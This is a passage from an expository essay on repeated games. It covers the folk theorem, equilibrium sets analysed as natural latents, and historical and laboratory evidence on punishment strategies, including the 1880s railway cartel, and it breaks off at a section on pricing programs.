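An agent that abandons the group's name in the naming game loses points immediately, whereas a player who stops cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma gains at first and can lose points for it only in later rounds. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect.

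The repeated game can have many equilibria, so it is a good place to test whether the equilibrium set is a natural latent.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and both always defect from then on. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects gets 5 today and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

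3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. No other punishment lowers this threshold, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever the other player does, and permanent punishment already holds the offender to 1.

Partial cooperation needs less patience. The players could take turns, with one defecting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. A player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 today, 5 tomorrow, 0 the day after and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). If that player defects instead and is punished forever, they get 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4.

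At δ = 0.2, both players defect in every round of any equilibrium. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff in that round by at least 1. Even receiving 5 instead of 1 in every later round would be worth only 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1 today, which just offsets the smallest possible loss, and the other player would have to accept 0 forever when defecting guarantees at least 1.

### The folk theorem

Folk theorems describe which feasible payoffs sufficiently patient players can sustain. Feasible payoffs are the average payoffs that the players can reach by mixing the outcomes of a single round.

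Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that patient enough players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some equilibrium of the single round does. The proof generalises permanent punishment by having players follow an arrangement that produces these payoffs until someone departs from it, and then play the single-round equilibrium forever. Nobody has a reason to abandon this punishment, because nobody gains by departing alone from an equilibrium.

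Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff. This is harder to prove because holding a player to their minmax payoff can also hurt the punishers, who may then prefer not to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore required a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including after a player deviates.

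In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two versions cover the same payoffs, since each player's single-round equilibrium payoff and minmax payoff are both 1. They cover different payoffs in another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples. Two players each choose C or D. If both choose C, each gets 1, and if both choose D, each gets −1. If only one chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Choosing C is better whatever the other player does, and no outcome is better for either player than both choosing C. But each player's minmax payoff is 0, so patient players can also be in an equilibrium where each averages 0.5, or even 0.1.

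To see how, suppose both players choose D whenever a public random signal is red, which happens in a quarter of rounds, and otherwise choose C. Each player averages 0.5 per round, so with δ = 0.9 the expected discounted payoff at the start of an ordinary round is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If anyone disobeys, both choose D in the next round and then return to the signal. A player who sees red and obeys gets −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Disobeying is worse, because it gives 0 in that round and 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 from the following rounds, which begin with the punishment. The comparison is the same during the punishment, because anyone who refuses to take part starts it again.

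In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, each player responds to a departure by holding the other to the minmax payoff for a number of rounds, and any further departure restarts the count. The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from departing, but not so long that a player who accepts it expects less than the minmax payoff.

With three or more players, there may be no way for everyone to punish everyone else at once. The players instead punish the offender for a while, then give the punishers slightly higher payoffs. This works only if players can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin's formal condition is that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

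Without this condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose three players each pick one of two options, and all get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The minmax payoff is 0, because any two players can mismatch and give the third 0. But whatever odds the players choose, at least two of them pick the same option with probability at least 1/2, so the third can get a match with probability at least 1/4 by picking it too. Let a be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Some player can always get at least 1/4 today and an average of at least a afterwards, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which means a ≥ 1/4 however patient the players are.

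The set of equilibria also depends on how equilibrium is defined. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players may call off a punishment that hurts the punishers, and find that in many games this rules out some cooperative outcomes. If rational players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they defect throughout. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of each player being irrational, in a suitably chosen way, restores nearly all the equilibrium payoffs of the infinite two-player game.

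*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a folk theorem for players who see only a public signal of everyone's actions. Its main condition is that the signal can distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

### A known game and a known theorem

As in the road example, the set of equilibria is constant for an observer who knows the game, so it can't explain why two players behave alike.

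The folk theorem is a constant even for an observer who doesn't know which game people are playing. An ideal reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what they know, and a proved theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics alone.

A real reasoner may not have worked out whether cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose a student knows the four payoffs and that δ = 0.6, but hasn't done the algebra and thinks yes and no are equally likely. Learning the answer would then give the student 1 bit of information. Suppose the student also expects pairs to cooperate half the time if the answer is yes and never if it is no. The answer is then an uncertain latent like any other, and a single pair that keeps cooperating would convince the student that it is yes.

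But the student can remove this bit without observing anyone, by multiplying both sides of an inequality by 0.4, whereas no calculation would reveal an unknown discount factor. The student's probabilities are also coherent only if the student treats the statement like the result of a hidden coin toss and ignores its logical connection to the payoffs. And if Alice has done the algebra and Bob hasn't, they make different predictions about the same players, so the guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's doesn't apply. A theorem can therefore be an informative latent for a limited reasoner, but only until the reasoner proves it.

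### When patience is unknown

Now suppose the observer can do all the algebra but doesn't know how patient the players are. The discount factor is 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability, and both players in a pair share it. Pairs with a discount factor of 0.2 always defect. Pairs with a discount factor of 0.6 settle on permanent cooperation half the time and permanent defection the other half. Let X1 and X2 be the two players' conduct.

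The equilibrium set now carries 1 bit, because it includes cooperation at 0.6 but not at 0.2. Any definition of equilibrium that agrees on these two cases gives the same latent up to relabelling, so disputes over definitions don't matter here.

A pair cooperates with probability 1/4. Each player's behavior therefore has 0.811 bits of entropy, all of it shared with the other player. If the observer learns that the pair is impatient, no correlation remains, because both players are certain to defect. If the observer learns that the pair is patient, the players' behavior still shares 1 bit. The mediation error of the equilibrium set is the average over the two cases, 0.5 bits.

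Only patient players cooperate, so cooperation leaves no uncertainty about whether a player is patient. Players defect with probability 3/4, and a player who defects is patient with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The redundancy error is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits.

| Latent | Mediation error, in bits | Redundancy error for each player, in bits |
|---|---|---|
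| A constant | 0.811 | 0 |
| The equilibrium set | 0.5 | 0.689 |
| The convention | 0 | 0 |

The convention, cooperation or defection, is an exact natural latent. The equilibrium set has a mediation error of 0.5 bits and two redundancy errors of 0.689 bits each, for a total of 1.877 bits when summed before rounding, more than twice the constant's total. In the stochastic form, the set's redundancy errors are zero because the second player's conduct adds no information about the set beyond the first's, but the mediation error is still 0.5 bits.

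A record of a thousand rounds leaves the same 0.689 bits of uncertainty as a record of one, because impatient players defect every time, and so do patient players who have settled on defection. The set also can't satisfy the mediation condition, because the two players share a history as well as a discount factor.

### From players to communities

The equilibrium set works better as a latent when the observables share a discount factor but no history. For example, suppose several fishing villages lie on the same coast, and storms might ruin the fishery before next season. This risk lowers the discount factor equally in every village, but the villages never deal with each other, so each arrives at its own way of fishing.

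Suppose each observable is the conduct of a whole village. Once the observer knows the discount factor, one village's conduct carries no information about another's, so the equilibrium set satisfies the mediation condition exactly.

How well the equilibrium set meets the redundancy condition depends on what happens inside a village. Suppose first that each village contains ten pairs of fishers, and that each pair settles separately. If people are patient, the chance that all ten pairs settle on defection is 1/1,024. An observer who sees a cooperating pair knows that people are patient. An observer who sees ten defecting pairs assigns a probability of 1/1,025 to people being patient, which leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Observers see ten defecting pairs about half the time, so the redundancy error is 0.006 bits. The equilibrium set is then very nearly a natural latent over two villages,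 with a total error of about 0.011 bits, while a constant latent leaves 0.989 bits unexplained.

Suppose instead that everyone in a village conforms to one convention. All ten pairs then reflect a single choice, and the redundancy error is 0.689 bits, the same as for one player. Two such villages share only 0.074 bits of information, so a constant latent nearly satisfies the mediation condition and has a far lower total error than the equilibrium set.

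An observer can still work out the equilibrium set by comparing enough villages. What counts is the number of independent choices, whether pairs or whole villages make them:

| Independent choices observed | Remaining uncertainty about the equilibrium set, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.689 |
| 2 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.006 |

With eleven conforming villages, any ten of them nearly determine the equilibrium set, so the set satisfies the weaker form of redundancy but not the strong one. Grouping the villages into provinces of ten makes the set satisfy the strong form too, as grouping did for the rolls of a loaded die.

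### Local conformity and global diversity

Real communities often resemble the conforming villages. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2015) describes a "local conformity/global diversity effect". People within a community behave more alike than their individual circumstances would suggest, because each gains by doing what the others do. But chance events influence which norm a community reaches, so communities that rarely interact can end up with different norms even if their circumstances are the same.

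When everyone in a community follows the same convention, an observer can easily learn it from any member, but the set of possible equilibria is hard to infer even from the whole community. An observer who travels between communities with different conventions can't reliably predict conduct abroad from the convention at home, but can tell from the differences that more than one equilibrium is possible.

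Two experiments that Young describes show this in groups of people who faced the same payoffs. In one, by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli, pairs looked at a picture of a face and earned a reward if they suggested the same name for it. In a typical run on a ring, where people played only with their four nearest neighbours, five local names had emerged by the tenth round. In a typical run where anyone could be paired with anyone, one name dominated by the tenth round and had displaced all the others by the twenty-fourth.

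In the other, by Edoardo Gallo, six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 tokens. Each side demanded a share, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 17. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 17 is an equilibrium. Eleven of the 13 groups reached a norm, and the buyers' customary share ranged from 9 to 14 tokens. An observer who saw only a group that had settled on 9 would see no evidence that 14 was also possible.

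Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 Illinois farm contracts from a 1995 survey. Under these contracts, a tenant farmer pays the landowner a share of the crop. In the north of the state, 94.8% of contracts gave the tenant half. In the south, only 14.0% did, while 31.0% gave the tenant three fifths and 53.5% gave two thirds.

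Suppose an observer thinks a farm is equally likely to be in the north or the south. Given these figures, learning whether the farm's contract splits the crop equally would leave 0.445 bits of uncertainty about the region. Learning this for ten contracts from the same region would leave less than 0.01 bits, if contracts within a region vary independently.

But the two regions don't have the same equilibrium set. Southern soil is poorer on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn the same income. Soil may well explain why southern tenants get more, but it can't easily explain why shares are so uniform. The best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, yet almost all northern farms use the equal split. Southern tenants also tend to get a larger share than northern tenants on soil of the same quality, although average wages are lower in the south. The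 Illinois data are therefore strong evidence of local conformity, but the experiments are stronger evidence that chance alone can lead similar communities to different conventions. Medicine may offer a better field example. Young reports that standard treatments for some conditions differ markedly between American regions even where the costs are similar.

Young's formal model is also relevant to the assumption that patient communities cooperate half the time. In one version, people revise their strategies one at a time. They usually choose the best response to what their neighbours are doing but occasionally make mistakes, and mistakes that lose them more payoff are rarer. If a game has two equilibria and mistakes are rare, then in the long run the community spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium where a player loses more by being the only one to switch.

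We can apply this to people who choose between always defecting and cooperating under the threat of permanent punishment. At δ = 0.6, a player in a cooperating pair gets 7.5 in total and would get 6.5 by switching to defection. A player in a defecting pair gets 2.5 and would get 1.5 by switching. Either switch lowers the player's total by 1, so the two conventions are equally common in the model.

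At δ = 0.9, a player loses 16 by leaving cooperation and still loses 1 by leaving defection, so in the long run nearly every patient community cooperates. A single village's conduct then almost reveals the equilibrium set, and the set and the convention become nearly the same variable. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but communities rarely stay in it, and an observer could visit many villages without learning that it is possible. If patient villages cooperated only one time in ten, for example, observing one conforming village would leave 0.948 bits of uncertainty about the equilibrium set, and observing ten would still leave 0.556.

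These are long-run results, and Young stresses that norms can persist for a very long time. The diversity among villages at any moment therefore depends partly on how recently they settled.

### Latents that only some people share

Each fisher shares a convention with a partner or a village, and a discount factor with everyone on the coast. A natural latent is a single variable over one fixed list of observables, so an analyst has to change the list to describe both the convention and the discount factor. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows many latents, each of which contributes to only some of the observables.

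The essay *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk that has a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. A good set of notebooks minimizes the total text the clerk fetches, whatever the visitor asks. The total can't fall below the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the total always equals that minimum. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same observables have approximately matching latents. This result resembles the uniqueness of natural latents but covers a whole system of variables.

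In the village example, the discount factor gets a tag for every fisher on the coast, and each convention only for the fishers who follow it. The discount factor takes 1 bit. A clerk who already has it needs another 0.5 bits on average for a convention, because the convention is uncertain only if people are patient. The clerk therefore fetches 1.5 bits to answer a question about one fisher, although the fisher's conduct has only 0.811 bits of entropy. The excess of 0.689 bits is exactly the redundancy error of the equilibrium set. If the question is about one fisher from each of ten pairs that settled separately, the clerk fetches 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 bits, and the minimum is 5.994. The excess of 0.006 bits is again the redundancy error.

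The score counts only the text that the clerk fetches, not the work of using it, so a clerk who can derive the folk theorem from a few axioms gains nothing from a notebook that proves it. This is true even though the essay's own example is a notebook on differential equations that serves both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. In the probabilistic version of the theory, a fact that is already certain is background knowledge and doesn't appear in any latent. Condensation therefore treats theorems much as natural latents do, and the essay lists the neglect of limited computing power among the theory's weaknesses.

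In a perfect condensation, each observable on its own must reveal every latent that contributes to it. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a looser version, "almost perfect condensation", in which an observer only needs to be able to recover a latent from a large enough number of the observables it contributes to. In its example, there are many biased dice, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. A single sum reveals little about either die, but an observer who sees enough sums can work out each die's bias.

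If every pair settles separately, the equilibrium set fits this version, because any ten pairs nearly determine it. In conforming villages, the number of people isn't enough, since a hundred fishers from one village leave 0.689 bits of uncertainty about the set, while ten fishers from ten different villages leave 0.006. *Research directions in condensation* raises the same difficulty for images, where clustered points give less information about a region's shape than the same number of scattered points. It proposes replacing the count with a condition on how well the observed points cover the region. For the villages, the corresponding condition is that the observer has seen someone from at least ten of them.

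## Punishment that is seldom seen: repeated games and an American railway cartel

Many punishments can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the permanent punishment from the previous section *grim trigger*. A milder strategy is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Tit-for-tat requires more patience than grim trigger, for which a δ of 1/2 is enough. With the same payoffs, a player facing tit-for-tat could defect once and then return to cooperating, earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next instead of 3 in both. Cooperating throughout is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

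If δ is that high and nobody makes mistakes, both schemes produce unbroken cooperation, so an observer cannot tell which one is in use. The same was true of the two punishments that the fishers never used.

### Waiting for someone to slip

Suppose that players occasionally defect by mistake. Under grim trigger, both players then defect for good. Under tit-for-tat, the partner retaliates in the next round while the player who slipped returns to cooperating, so the two take turns defecting. One mistake therefore reveals which strategy the players are using, except in rare cases, such as a mistake in the last round.

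Suppose all the pairs in a community share one of the two schemes, with equal odds, and each observable is one pair's history over 100 rounds. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the probability that a pair makes no mistakes in its 200 choices is 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134. The history reveals the scheme unless it contains no mistakes, in which case the observer has one bit of uncertainty, so the redundancy error is 0.134 bits. If each player errs in 0.1% of rounds, the error is 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.819 bits.

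The scheme mediates exactly between pairs, because one pair's mistakes carry no information about another's. Without the scheme, two histories are correlated only to the extent that both contain a mistake. At a 1% error rate, a constant therefore leaves (1 − 0.134)² = 0.750 bits unexplained. In bits, for two pairs:

| Each player errs | Scheme left undetermined by one pair | Total error of the scheme | Total error of a constant |
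|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.134 | 0.268 | 0.750 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.819 | 1.637 | 0.033 |
| 0.01% of the time | 0.980 | 1.960 | 0.0004 |
| never | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The constant has the lower total when the error rate is below about 0.66%. Deliberate departures can reveal the punishment scheme just as mistakes do, but a more effective punishment makes such departures rarer and so leaves less evidence of what the punishment is.

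The scheme does much worse as a latent between the two members of one pair. Under grim trigger, each player's first defection comes within a round of the other's. If each errs 1% of the time and nobody errs again after the first defection, their records share about 5.2 bits of information even for an observer who knows the scheme. Nearly all of this is information about when defection began, so the observer would need to know the pair's history as well as its rules to explain it.

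### Reading the strategies themselves

If the players have written their strategies down, for instance in a contract or a computer program, an observer can read them without waiting for a mistake. Let X1 and X2 now be the two players' complete strategies, with δ at least 2/3. With probability 1/2, both players always defect. Otherwise, each tosses a private coin to choose between grim trigger and tit-for-tat. This is an equilibrium because cooperating is the best response to grim trigger and to tit-for-tat, and defecting is the best response to a partner who always defects.

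The label "punishes defection" applies to grim trigger and tit-for-tat but not to always defecting, which doesn't depend on the partner's conduct. The label meets Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent, since the two players' strategies always carry the same label and are independent once it is known. Each strategy has 1.5 bits of entropy and the pair has 2, so they share exactly 1 bit, which is the entropy of the label. If one player punishes defection, so does the other, but the first player's strategy doesn't reveal whether the second would forgive.

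This depends on the private coins. If both players learned from the same teacher and always use the same punishment, the exact natural latent is the whole strategy, which contains 1.5 bits. If their punishments match 90% of the time, there is no exact natural latent, and the label leaves 0.266 bits unexplained (half of the 0.531 bits that two such choices share).

In the version with private coins, error-free play reveals everything the strategies share, since pairs that punish defection cooperate and the other pairs defect. But in general, a player who cooperates may not be one who would punish defection. At δ = 0.9, a player who always defects gets a total of 50 against a partner who never punishes and 14 against one who uses grim trigger, while cooperating gets 30 against either. Cooperation therefore survives as long as no more than 4/9 of cooperative players would never punish, because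 the rest are enough to deter defection. If each cooperative player's type is independent of the other's, the two strategies share the label "cooperates with a cooperator" but not "punishes defection".

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit programs to act for them, where each program can be compared with the others as a file. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes one such program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1, so the threat works without any later rounds in which to carry it out. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games, summarised in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008), that any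 payoffs giving each player at least what they could guarantee alone are possible in equilibrium, even in a one-shot game.

Here the threat can be read in either file, although neither program ever carries it out. But exact copies also share their formatting. Suppose the program has 1,024 equally likely versions that differ only in spacing and comments. The players must submit the same version to cooperate, so the exact natural latent includes the version, and all 10 bits it carries are about formatting.

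Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". They instead study programs that run their opponents' programs, and so respond identically to any two that behave the same. Players who use these programs can format their files independently. The formatting is then no longer part of what the files share, just as the choice of punishment was no longer shared when each player tossed a private coin.

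### A theory in which punishments happen

Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each could profit by secretly selling more than its share. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, objected that in earlier theories of such agreements "the deterrent mechanisms are never observed". They mention makers of high-voltage switchgear who used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to submit the low bid. If every firm would notice a low bid out of turn, no firm makes one, so an economist sees only high prices and never the punishment that deters cheating.

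Green and Porter's model adds noise. Firms see only the market price, not each other's output, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. Each firm restricts its output until the price drops below an agreed trigger. They all then compete for a fixed period, each producing whatever is best for it given the others' output, before restricting output again.

A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. In equilibrium, these effects balance and no firm cheats. Price wars still occur because demand is sometimes weak. The firms fight even though they know weak demand is the cause, because if they ignored low prices, each firm would have a reason to overproduce the rest of the time. A firm also cannot gain by sitting out the price war, because the war, like the punishment in Friedman's proof, is an equilibrium of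 the single-period game.

To illustrate, Green and Porter use a trigger that weak demand sets off in 2.5% of normal weeks and a price war of ten weeks, so an average of forty normal weeks pass between wars. If a firm discounts future profit by 0.1% a week, a price war costs it about eight weeks of the extra profit from collusion. The loss is less than ten weeks' worth because another war might have started in that time anyway. If cheating for one week raised the chance of a war from 2.5% to 50%, the expected cost would be 0.475 × 8, or about 3.8 weeks of that extra profit, and the firm would benefit from cheating only if its one-week gain were larger than this.

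These firms are in a normal phase 80% of the time. Someone who knows how much each firm produces in each phase can infer the phase from any one firm's output in a given week, and can infer every firm's output from the phase. The phase is therefore an exact natural latent over the firms, with an entropy of 0.722 bits. It resembles the traffic light at the junction, except that the firms' own agreement sets how they respond to the signal.

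The enforcement scheme consists of the trigger price and the length of the war, both of which stay fixed for much longer than any phase lasts. Each firm's output record shows how long the wars are. The output and price records together put bounds on the trigger price, which is above every price that started a war and no higher than any normal-phase price that didn't. Green and Porter state that an economist with enough price data can estimate both numbers. At those rates, the chance of seeing no price war in 328 weeks is about 1 in 4,000, so this scheme regularly leaves evidence of itself, unlike grim trigger among careful players.

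### The Joint Executive Committee

Green and Porter thought the American railways of the 1880s fitted their model well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of between three and five railways that carried grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the East Coast. Cartels were still legal, and the railways had a strong motive to form one because competition tended to push rates down towards the cost of carrying one more load, which was small compared with the high cost of laying track.

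In a lecture on the cartel, Ellison (2022) describes how the railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run it. Fink announced the official rate every week and had people count the cars of grain that left Chicago under each railway's name. This made quantities easy to check, but not rates, since a railway could secretly offer a shipper a discount. Green and Porter's formal model instead has public prices and hidden output, although they suggest that a version in which firms watch their market shares would be closer to earlier thinking about cartels.

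In a 1983 study, Robert Porter examined 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886. The official rate averaged 24.6 cents per 100 pounds but ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. Porter hypothesized that the price wars might be evidence that the cartel worked, whereas earlier writers had taken them as evidence that it kept failing.

To test it, Porter had to separate changes in the railways' behaviour from changes in demand and cost. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain more cheaply than trains did, but ice closed the route for months each year. He assumed that the opening of the lakes reduced demand for rail without directly changing how the railways set their rates. He also assumed that a switch between cooperation and a price war changed rates without directly changing demand. With one variable directly affecting only demand and the other only pricing, he could estimate both.

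Porter did this first using press reports of price wars, and then without the reports, treating whether a price war was under way as unobserved. The second method fits two pricing equations that differ only in their level, and estimates the probability that a price war was under way in each week. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in cost and demand could explain rates without a switch in behaviour.

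The hidden phase is the kind of latent that the radio studies looked for, and identifying it requires a similar assumption. Ellison explains that two equations with bell-shaped errors can produce the same data as one equation whose errors cluster around two values. An economist can therefore recover the phases only by assuming a shape for the errors.

Records also disagree about when the price wars took place. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compare three. According to press reports, the cartel was stable in 203 of the 328 weeks. Porter's estimates give 246. The Aldrich Report, a Senate report of 1893, lists the rates the railways were supposed to charge, and the cartel's rate matched the recommended one in 251 weeks.

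| Year | Weeks of data | Stable, from press reports | Stable, from Porter's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |

The yearly gaps add up to 57 weeks, so the press reports and Porter's estimates disagree about at least 17% of the total. In some of these weeks, newspapers may have reported discounts too small or too rare to affect the general level of rates. Even so, the phase is a less exact latent for a historian than for the firms in the model.

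### What set off the price wars

Green and Porter's theory is about what starts a price war, so finding that rates switched between two levels tests it only in part. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, used the same cartel to compare their theory with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. In the rival theory, cartel members are most tempted to cheat when demand is high and likely to fall, because cheating then brings a large profit and later punishment takes little away. The cartel can prevent this by lowering its price in advance, without a price war. Ellison found "some support" for Green and Porter's theory.

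According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison allowed the probability of a price war to depend on recent events. He found evidence that random shocks to demand started the wars, and no evidence that predictable cycles in demand affected rates. He also used the market shares of individual railways to construct four possible signs of cheating, such as an unusually large share for one railway, and found little evidence that any of them started a war.

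Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion about triggers. They used futures prices to calculate what traders expected grain to cost in New York, and found that price wars followed large errors in those expectations. They disagree with Ellison about the predictable cycles, estimating that the railways' markups did vary with the expected opening and closing of the lakes, as they would in a cartel that planned for the seasons.

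The result about market shares casts some doubt on the idea that the price wars deterred cheating. In Green and Porter's model, the trigger deters cheating because cheating makes a war more likely. A railway that secretly offered discounts would have taken grain from the others, and its share would have risen in Fink's counts. A general fall in demand would have left the shares much as they were. If the wars followed bad news about demand rather than suspicious changes in shares, it is hard to see how they would have deterred a railway from offering a discount. But shares also change for reasons other than cheating, and the data include only a handful of price wars, so a weak link between shares and wars would be easy to miss.

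Other explanations don't require a punishment scheme. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model a cartel that expects to lose business when the lakes open, and show that before the opening it can't sustain the rate that would maximise joint profit. The expected loss of business has much the same effect as a lower discount factor, because firms have less to lose from a later punishment.

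New competitors may also have destabilized the cartel. Another line, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered the market in mid-1883, and by Porter's estimates, 45 of the 82 unstable weeks came in 1884 and 1885. *The JEC Revisited* points to debt instead. Its model implies that indebted firms are less likely to keep to an agreement, and the express-delivery cartel of the same period, in which every firm was a creditor, had no breakdowns.

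Whether a price war was a punishment or a collapse of the cartel, all the railways cut their rates together and later raised them together. Any one railway's rates would therefore show that a price war was under way, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the war was part of the agreement or a failure of it. If a collapsed cartel had a one in ten chance of re-forming each week, its price war would last exactly ten weeks less than 4% of the time, so a run of ten-week wars would be strong evidence of a plan. But Green and Porter note that firms could make the length of a war depend on how far the price had fallen, so wars of varying length would fit either explanation.

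Even if Green and Porter are right about the railways, the price wars show only what followed a bad signal. In their model no firm ever cheats, and the firms cannot punish one member more than another. A cartel that caught a member cheating might have punished that member quite differently. If the threat of that punishment worked, the cartel never had to carry it out, so it would not appear in the 328 weeks of rates.

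### Inferring strategies in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, so they avoid most of the railway historian's problems. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines 15 studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round, a pair plays another with a fixed probability, which takes the place of the discount factor. When the game ends, participants get new partners and start again.

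Strategies were still hard to identify, because there are infinitely many of them and a participant's choices show only what their strategy does in the situations that arose. Successful cooperation makes strategies even harder to identify because, as Dal Bó and Fréchette put it, "coordination creates a lack of variation".

Their preferred method starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each participant uses the same one in every game, with occasional mistakes. It then finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely. Because it combines each participant's games, it can use evidence from the few in which cooperation broke down. Someone who cooperates throughout nine games but punishes a defection in the tenth was probably prepared to punish defection in all ten.

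Anna Dreber and colleagues ran an experiment with payoffs close to those in this section, except that a lone cooperator did somewhat worse. The chance of another round was 0.75. By the survey's estimates, 30% of participants always defected, 40% used tit-for-tat, 21% used grim trigger and 9% used suspicious tit-for-tat, which starts by defecting and then copies the partner.

On these figures, play rarely separates the two main punishments, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Both cooperate throughout with a partner who uses either of them, and both cooperate once and then defect against a partner who always defects. Only suspicious tit-for-tat distinguishes them, because it defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. In the third round, tit-for-tat cooperates in return, while grim trigger keeps defecting. A participant meets such a partner in 9% of games, and a game lasts at least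 three rounds with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, so about 5% of games separate the two strategies. After the 27 games in this experiment, about a quarter of those who use either strategy would never have played such a game, if nobody made mistakes.

Experimenters can also ask participants to submit a complete strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette did this in a later experiment, using the payoffs and the 0.75 chance of another round from one of their earlier experiments. In the earlier experiment, their method had attributed tit-for-tat to 55% of participants and grim trigger to 2%. When participants submitted strategies, 30% chose tit-for-tat and 35% chose grim trigger. The combined shares are fairly similar, at 57% and 65%, but the split between the two strategies is very different.

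This single comparison is limited evidence. The participants were different, and the estimates for the earlier experiment assign 41% of people to strategies outside the five most common ones. With a 0.5 chance of another round, even the combined share differs, at 24% in the estimates and 55% in the submitted strategies. Asking people for a strategy may also change how they play. When Dal Bó and Fréchette applied their method to the choices of participants who had also submitted strategies, the estimates broadly matched the submitted strategies. But they warn that leaving a popular strategy off the list of candidates can badly distort the estimates, because the method assigns that strategy's users to the most similar one listed.

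In 15 of the survey's 17 sets of results, most participants used one of three strategies, which were always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation is usually rare, though it reaches 24% in one experiment, so some people who cooperate may not be prepared to punish defection. Many of those who do punish use a threat that they would do better not to carry out. If both players use tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake, a partner who retaliates gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Letting the mistake pass gives that partner 3 every round, which is worth more whenever δ is above 2/3.

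*Beliefs in Repeated Games* reports an experiment in which participants correctly identified the kinds of strategy others were using, but tended to underestimate how often others used less cooperative ones. Outside observers may be too quick to infer punishment. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people tried to work out players' strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. Their guess would often have been right in these experiments, but it came from their expectations and not from the record. An experimenter can find out how a cooperative player would respond to defection by taking control of the partner and defecting on purpose.

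## Pricing programs and artificial agents that learn to punish

When the players are computer programs, it is easy to take control of one and make it defect. Economists have done this with programs that learn to set prices by trial and error. Separately trained pairs of these programs reach similar profits and respond to a price cut in broadly similar ways. The details differ from pair to pair, and economists disagree about whether the response is a punishment.

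### Forcing a program to cut its price

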